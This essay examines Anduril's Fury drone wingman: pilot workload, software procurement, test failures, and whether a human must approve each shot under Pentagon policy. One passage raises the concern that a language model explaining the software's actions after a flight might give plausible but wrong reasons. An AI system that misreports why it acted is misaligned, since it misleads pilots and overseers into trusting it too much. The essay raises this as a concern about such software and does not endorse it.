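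Chlan is right that giving orders to a whole team saves effort. But the technician wasn't flying an airplane and the enemy was imaginary, while an F-22 pilot is alone in the cockpit and has to fly the fighter and watch for enemies. The magazine also said it was impossible to know how much of the demonstration Anduril had programmed in advance.

The pilot's workload depends as much on how often each aircraft needs input as on the number of aircraft. If each Fury needed ten seconds of the pilot's attention every minute, two would take a third of the pilot's time and six would take all of it. Software that needs input less often would let one pilot manage more aircraft, but it would also make more decisions without the pilot. This is the basic tradeoff in Schimpf's plan to scale up, and better screens or voice commands can only partly ease it.

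The Air Force has begun to study the problem with other aircraft. At Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, testers flew an F-15E and an F-16 with two XQ-58 drones in a two-against-two exercise, with the opponents beyond visual range. They mainly wanted to measure the workload of a pilot directing the drones, according to Aerospace America (2026). They recommended ways to show the pilot what the software is doing and what it will do next. Major Trent McMullen, who described the work, said that making the software agents had been easier than fitting them to older hardware and data links. The F-22 could present the same difficulty, because the US military designed it long before planning to pair fighters with CCAs.

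Trust affects workload too, because a pilot who can't predict a Fury will keep checking on it. Anduril admits that in early 2025 it still needed to explain better why its software took particular actions in tests, and to make the software's behavior feel natural to military pilots. It hired former fighter pilots and built tools for planning and reviewing missions. Jensen wants airmen to be able to ask a language model after a flight why the software acted as it did. This would help only if the explanation matched the actual cause, since a plausible but wrong answer could lead pilots to trust the aircraft too much.

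### Whose software flies the Fury?

Anduril writes the Fury's flight autonomy, but the Air Force buys mission autonomy separately. The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a government-owned standard for connecting the two, makes this possible. Every compliant aircraft carries its own safety-critical flight software, and any compliant mission system must be able to connect to it. Shield AI can therefore change its mission software without rebuilding the Fury's flight software.

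The main reason is bargaining power. If only the aircraft's maker could update its software, the Air Force would have to accept that company's price and pace for decades. Instead, it has a pool of six suppliers: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI. The Air Force will pay the full license fee only if the software meets its users' needs, according to the service's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*.

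Anduril, Collins and Shield AI are competing to become the main supplier for Increment 1. The first six-month round began in June 2026, so it should end in December. One or two companies will then enter a second round, and the Air Force plans to choose a winner by summer 2027. Colonel Helfrich told reporters, including DefenseScoop, that the Air Force would hold a large fly-off at the three-year point and decide whether to stay with that winner.

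Anduril therefore doesn't control how the Fury will behave in combat. Mission autonomy software makes the choices about risk and position that Schimpf described to Wolfe. A rival may supply that software, so his account may partly describe another company's product. Lattice could also end up on the General Atomics aircraft.

Schimpf told Wolfe in 2024 that having one software platform, Lattice, across Anduril's products had been "a huge enabler." But in mid-2025 Anduril learned that the Air Force had not picked its mission autonomy for the next stage of prototyping. Anduril had already begun rebuilding the software and kept funding the work itself, and Lattice earned a place in the current competition a year later. The recovery is to Anduril's credit, but the earlier loss shows that its experience with border towers and air defense didn't transfer to air combat as easily as a shared platform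 might suggest.

Separate buying also creates a problem for pilots. Two systems can follow the same standard and accept the same order, yet choose different routes or take different risks. Both systems completed the same test cards in February, but they might still act differently in a fight. Jensen has noted that the systems are neither the same nor fully equal. If the Air Force changes supplier after three years, pilots will have to relearn how the aircraft beside them carries out their orders, even though it looks the same.

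### Crashes and test failures

The clearest CCA failure so far was the crash of a General Atomics prototype in April 2026, during a test at a company-owned airport in California. General Atomics blamed "an autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity," changed the software and resumed flying about a month later. Helfrich said the crash did not affect the production decision.

An autopilot that works from the wrong weight or balance can move the controls too much or too little. Replacing the mission autonomy wouldn't fix such a fault, which is in the software that keeps the aircraft flying. The crash shows why a fighter pilot depends on the aircraft's maker even when another company supplies the mission autonomy, though it doesn't show that the Fury has the same defect.

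Anduril had its own run of bad news in late 2025. In *Anduril CEO*, an article for the news site Semafor, Albergotti (2025) mentions crashing drones, failing undersea vehicles and testing mishaps, but does not say whether any involved the Fury. Schimpf replied that December, "This is what happens when you disrupt an industry." He said people would look for ways to knock Anduril down and that its established competitors would "fight dirty."

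Competitors certainly have a motive, but that doesn't show whether the systems worked. Reuters, whose sources included former Anduril staff and military officials, had found that some of Anduril's drones performed worse than the company claimed. Anduril's better defense is the value of trial and error, which Schimpf had argued to Wolfe a year earlier when he praised Elon Musk for celebrating failures and moving fast. Companies run tests to find faults, and one that never breaks anything may be testing too gently. But this defense doesn't fully answer the Reuters report, because some of those drones had disappointed in combat in Ukraine.

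It also gets weaker as the Fury moves closer to crewed aircraft. A fault that causes a crash on an empty range wastes money and time, but beside an F-22 it could kill the pilot the Fury is supposed to protect.

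## Who decides to fire

Schimpf thinks a human should be accountable for what every weapon does. He has also said that drones should get a person's approval before they attack, but he described this as a starting point for automation and left open how far it should go. Pentagon policy doesn't require a person to approve each shot. If the Fury one day fires without that approval, it will be consistent with most of what Schimpf has said.

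### Schimpf's statements since 2023

Senator Schumer's office lists Schimpf among the participants in a December 2023 Senate forum on AI and national security. In his statement to the forum, he urged Congress to regulate how the military uses AI weapons rather than how companies develop them. He said testing builds trust, and that some weapons already strike autonomously within limits that commanders set.

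There is a good case for regulating use rather than development. Software that finds ships can help a drone photograph them or sink them, so a rule against developing it would block both uses. But a government can change its rules on use much faster than it can build a weapon. Once the Air Force owns aircraft that can fire on their own, it needs only a new policy to let them.

In July 2024 Axios asked Schimpf when robots alone would wage wars. "My take is never," he replied, arguing that wars are about forcing people to give in to a political demand. That's a reasonable point about the purpose of war, but it doesn't rule out machines deciding when to fire, because people could still start a war and surrender at the end of it if machines chose every target in between.

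In a January 2025 conversation with George, Schimpf said the commander who employs a weapon is "accountable for the impact of those weapons," and that the United States should have this system. He called "full-blown AI deciding who lives and dies" crazy and said nobody wants it. When George asked how automated a conflict could become within ten years, Schimpf imagined sending waves of drones to help capture an airfield. The drones would find threats and prompt a human to decide whether to engage.

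But Schimpf then said that the extent of automation was "a matter of policy and degree and scope" that Anduril would work out with the military. Anduril would begin with a "crawl phase" of simple, predictable automation, but he didn't want to design anything that "precludes more advanced forms of this over time."

### Is human approval a principle or a stage?

Requiring human approval before a weapon fires looks like a temporary stage, because Schimpf commits himself firmly only to accountability. A commander can be accountable for a weapon whether or not it needs approval before firing. This is already the case for the weapons Schimpf mentioned to the Senate forum, which strike on their own within a commander's limits.

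The best evidence against this reading is Schimpf's remark about AI deciding who lives and dies. But "full-blown" is vague. Suppose a commander lets a Fury shoot at any aircraft of a certain type within a set block of airspace for twenty minutes. The commander has made a decision, and so has the software that picks out a particular aircraft and its pilot. We can't tell from the remark whether Schimpf would consider this crazy or acceptable.

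His example of drone defense also suggests a move toward less human approval over time. An operator may have only minutes before a drone strikes, and Schimpf doubted that a panicked person could make the best decision. He wanted software to identify threats, suggest responses and then "just automatically carry it out from there." He said there was no choice because time was too short. A pilot may have very little time when an enemy fighter comes into range, so the same argument could justify automating the Fury's shots.

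Schimpf's 2026 interviews with *Fortune* don't settle who decides to fire. In May he told Garfinkle that his vision of future war involves the "destruction of infrastructure, not killing." That doesn't fit well with the Fury's first role, air-to-air combat, because shooting down a crewed fighter may well kill its pilot. In June he talked about economic warfare and supplies of missiles and minerals (Lazarus, 2026, *Anduril CEO Brian Schimpf says economic warfare is the ‘new normal’*).

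### What his colleagues and the Air Force say

An audience member at a January 2026 conference asked Jason Levin, the Anduril engineering executive, how the company would keep autonomous fighters from attacking friendly aircraft. Levin answered that Anduril was working to keep a "human on the loop" so that "the human can make final decisions on which targets to engage," according to Aerospace America's *Anduril Industries Talks Autonomy, Fury’s History-Making Flight and What Comes Next*.

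In the Pentagon's terms, that is a human *in* the loop. Levin's description is more informative than his label, and it is closer to a commitment than anything Schimpf told George. But Levin says only that a person "can" make the decision, not that one must, so the aircraft might also have a setting that doesn't wait for a person.

Luckey emphasizes the ability to stop a weapon. CBS News reported in May 2025 that he said every Anduril product has a "kill switch" that lets people intervene. This is a weaker safeguard than requiring approval to fire, because an enemy who jams the radio keeps an aircraft that needs approval from firing, but leaves no way for a person to stop one that fires by default. Anduril could program the aircraft to hold fire whenever it loses contact, but then it would again need a working link to shoot.

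Luckey hopes to have one person command a hundred aircraft, which would also make it hard for that person to approve every shot. If each aircraft needed one decision every ten minutes, that person would have to make one every six seconds. With five aircraft, it would be one every two minutes.

In a May 2026 interview, Anduril's president, Chris Brose, described a pilot flying with "three or four or five" robotic wingmen (Douthat, 2026, *Our Military Is Built for the Wrong Century*). He said the aircraft weren't yet advanced enough to operate without human supervision. He also wanted the supervisor to fly nearby, partly because a pilot close to the aircraft is more likely to stay in contact when an enemy jams communications.

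But Brose was more open than Schimpf about what might come later. "I absolutely can imagine a world where we build lethal autonomous weapons," he said. He would set a far higher bar for a machine that hunts targets than for one that protects people from incoming missiles. That distinction is sensible but hard to apply to the Fury, which protects the pilot behind it by flying ahead and attacking enemies first. The Air Force could therefore describe the same shot as defense or offense.

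The Air Force says a human always keeps command of the aircraft, and in the July 2026 missile test a person decided to fire. We can't tell from either fact what the rule will be in combat, where a commander might approve targets one by one or approve a whole category before takeoff.

### What Pentagon policy requires

The main policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Weapons must also complete an attack within the time, area and other limits the commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't do so must end the attack or get more input from an operator.

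Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive doesn't make clear what an "appropriate level" is or who determines it. The best defense of the wording is that one level wouldn't suit every weapon. A system that shoots down rockets over a base has seconds to act and seldom aims at people, while a drone searching a city has more time and far more ways to kill the wrong person. The vagueness is therefore reasonable in a policy that covers both, but it means nobody can work out the Fury's firing rule from the directive.

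The directive is more specific about who must approve a new weapon. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt unless the military intends it to work autonomously in some mode. This matters because Schimpf wants to leave room for more autonomy. The Fury needs no senior review if it only attacks targets that a person has selected, but it would need review if a software update added a mode in which it selected its own targets.

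A weapon can avoid that review in two ways. The deputy secretary of defense can waive it for urgent military need, according to Breaking Defense. The directive also exempts some weapons that an operator supervises, including ones that defend crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks and target equipment, not people. A Fury that shot down missiles heading for the F-22 behind it could arguably qualify for this exemption.

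When the Pentagon revised the directive in 2023, the CCA program fell outside it because it was still an experiment. That reason no longer applies now that the Fury is in production, so the Pentagon should have either senior approvals for the aircraft or a written finding that it is exempt. It could publish which it has without revealing anything about tactics.

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gives the deadline as early September, but it is unclear whether a new version has taken effect. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions." That goes further than the 2023 text, but it depends on which decisions count as critical. The Pentagon might treat approving a patrol area as critical but not each shot inside it.

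Congress may add rules. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defense bill that a Senate committee finished on June 10. The bill would require a way for people to intervene or end an attack, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. It would also set up a repository of failures and near misses. These would be improvements, but the bill keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and was far from becoming law. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon.

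### Should Anduril leave it to policy?

Brose gave the fullest defense of letting the government decide the extent of autonomy. He told Douthat that companies shouldn't have a veto over how the military uses their technology, because that decision belongs to the American people and their representatives. He said a company that can't accept this should decline the work. His example was the AI company Anthropic, which had refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon retaliated with what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions."

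Brose is right that a weapons company shouldn't decide which wars the United States fights. But Anduril also helps shape the policy it promises to follow. Schimpf advised the Senate on what to regulate. Terrill (2026) reports in *Anduril’s Palmer Luckey envisions missiles made in car factories, underground battles* that Luckey now co-leads Project Meridian, a Pentagon effort to plan for future warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the project on September 30, along with a new command for autonomous warfare. Turse (2026) argues in *Pete Hegseth’s Military of the Future* that the project puts people who sell weapons in charge of planning what the military will need.

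Anduril also makes choices before any policy applies. It could build a Fury that physically cannot launch a missile without a fresh approval, and offer that to the Air Force. This wouldn't give Anduril a veto, because the Air Force could buy something else. Schimpf's preference for keeping later options open is also a decision, and Anduril can't attribute it entirely to the government.

### The objection to delegating killing

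UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in May 2025 that lethal autonomous weapons are "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant" and that international law should ban them. Human Rights Watch, which calls them "killer robots," argues that human judgment is essential to complying with the laws of war. Those laws require an attacker to tell soldiers from civilians and to weigh the harm an attack might do to bystanders. These judgments can depend on details that the software's developers did not foresee.

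Schimpf replied to George that it is unethical *not* to apply the technology, because it can give people better information for critical decisions. This is a good argument for software that helps a pilot identify a target, but it doesn't justify taking the decision to fire away from the pilot, who could have the better information and still decide.

Luckey's reply does address weapons that act alone. He told CBS that there is "no moral high ground" in a land mine that can't tell a school bus from Russian armor. He is right that a weapon is better if it can tell targets apart, but the alternative to a Fury that picks its own targets is a Fury that waits for a pilot to decide, not a land mine.

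Brose replied more convincingly that the setting matters. Before a war, the United States can declare an area of active hostilities and warn airlines and ships to stay out, which makes an autonomous weapon less likely to kill civilians. This argument is fairly persuasive for air combat over open ocean but much weaker near cities, and an airliner can still stray into the area. The warning also does nothing to protect other American aircraft, which will be in the same area.

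A ban on autonomous weapons need not stop the Air Force from using the Fury if a person approves each shot. It would rule out the later stages that Schimpf wants to keep available, making human approval a permanent requirement, at least for countries that obeyed it. The remaining argument against a ban is that China might not obey it, and a Fury that has to wait for approval could lose to an aircraft that doesn't. The strength of that argument depends on how long approval takes, which the Air Force can measure.

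### Does approval mean anything at combat speed?

Douthat, a *New York Times* columnist, asked Brose whether the person in the loop might become "a rubber stamp." He worried that combat could move so quickly that the person would just accept whatever the software recommends, and that no mid-level soldier would want to overrule it. Brose said it depended on the context and went on to talk about declared war zones. He was arguing that less human control might sometimes be acceptable, which didn't answer the worry that approval could become a formality where the rules still require it.

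Schimpf gave a better answer when he told George that he expects automation to take over mechanical tasks and leave people with "much better context" for decisions. If the Fury flies itself and tracks the target, the pilot has more time to consider whether to shoot. But Schimpf also described how software in Ukraine had shortened the time from satellite image to approved target. If commanders use the time they save to approve more targets, they give each decision no more thought than before.

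A high rate of agreement between pilots and software is weak evidence that pilot approval prevents mistakes. Suppose the software requests permission to fire 1,000 times and is right 990 times. A pilot who always says yes will be right 99 percent of the time but will approve all ten mistakes. A pilot who has time to check might catch eight of them. Nearly all the safety value of approval comes from those ten cases.

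The Air Force could test this by planting friendly aircraft among the targets in a simulator and counting how often pilots refuse to fire. It should also count the enemies that escape or shoot first while a pilot is checking. If pilots catch most of the planted errors at realistic speed, the rubber-stamp objection to the Fury is much weaker. If they catch hardly any, the Air Force should either give them more time or stop presenting their approval as a safeguard.

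### When a Fury shoots down a friendly aircraft

The last objection is that when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong person, it may be that nobody can fairly be blamed, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. Schimpf answers with his accountability rule, and the Pentagon official who spoke to NOTUS similarly placed responsibility with "the human operator and the chain of command."

Imagine that an F-22 pilot sends a Fury to search an area. It reports an enemy fighter, and the pilot approves the shot. The enemy then jams the link before the Fury fires. An American F-35 crosses the area, and the Fury shoots it down instead. Several different failures could produce this accident:

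| What went wrong | Who could best have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The orders let a jammed Fury finish an attack where friendly aircraft were flying | Commander |
| The pilot missed a warning that an F-35 was close to the target | Pilot |
| The mission autonomy software switched from the enemy fighter to the F-35 | Software supplier |
| A fault in the aircraft gave that software the wrong position | Anduril |

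Under Schimpf's rule, the answer in every row is the commander. One advantage is that the F-35 pilot's family would know who has to answer to them. Another is that commanders would have a reason to demand good tests before they send a Fury to war. Militaries also commonly hold commanders responsible for failures they didn't personally cause.

The rule is less clear about who "employs" the weapon. The commander wrote the orders, but the pilot chose the target and approved the shot. In the second row, the pilot seems more at fault. In the other three rows, the pilot approved an attack on a real enemy and then had no way to call it off.

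It also doesn't separate answering for an accident from being to blame for it. In the third row, the commander may have relied on test results that didn't show the fault. It would be unfair to punish the commander for a defect that only an engineer could have found. But if nobody punishes the commander and the rule covers nobody else, the gap remains.

The responsibility of the software supplier, which may not be Anduril, should depend on what it knew. A supplier that had seen the software switch targets in tests and kept quiet would deserve more blame than the commander. One whose warning the Air Force had ignored would deserve much less. Schimpf's rule doesn't distinguish between them.

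Anduril's position is just as unsettled. Brose told Douthat that a weapons company should bear the cost if it delivers late or underperforms on a contract. He was talking about production, and it isn't clear whether he would say the same about a faulty aircraft that killed an American pilot. Only Anduril can find and fix a fault in the Fury's design, though a commander can answer for the decision to use it.

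Investigators would first have to establish which row of the table applied. They would need to know what the sensors detected, when the link failed and why the software chose the F-35. If two companies had supplied the software, each would have a reason to blame the other. The target records described in the Senate's draft bill would help a great deal, and the Air Force could require them by contract without waiting for Congress.

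The directive's rule about ending an attack might not have prevented the accident. The rule helps when the software can detect that it has gone outside its limits, but this Fury had misidentified the F-35 as the approved target and would have detected no error. A stricter rule, requiring a Fury to abandon any attack if it loses contact before firing, would have saved the F-35, but it would also let an enemy protect its fighters by jamming communications.

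The case gets harder if the Air Force later drops the approval step. The pilot would then have no part in the decision, and the commander would have to answer for a target that no person chose.
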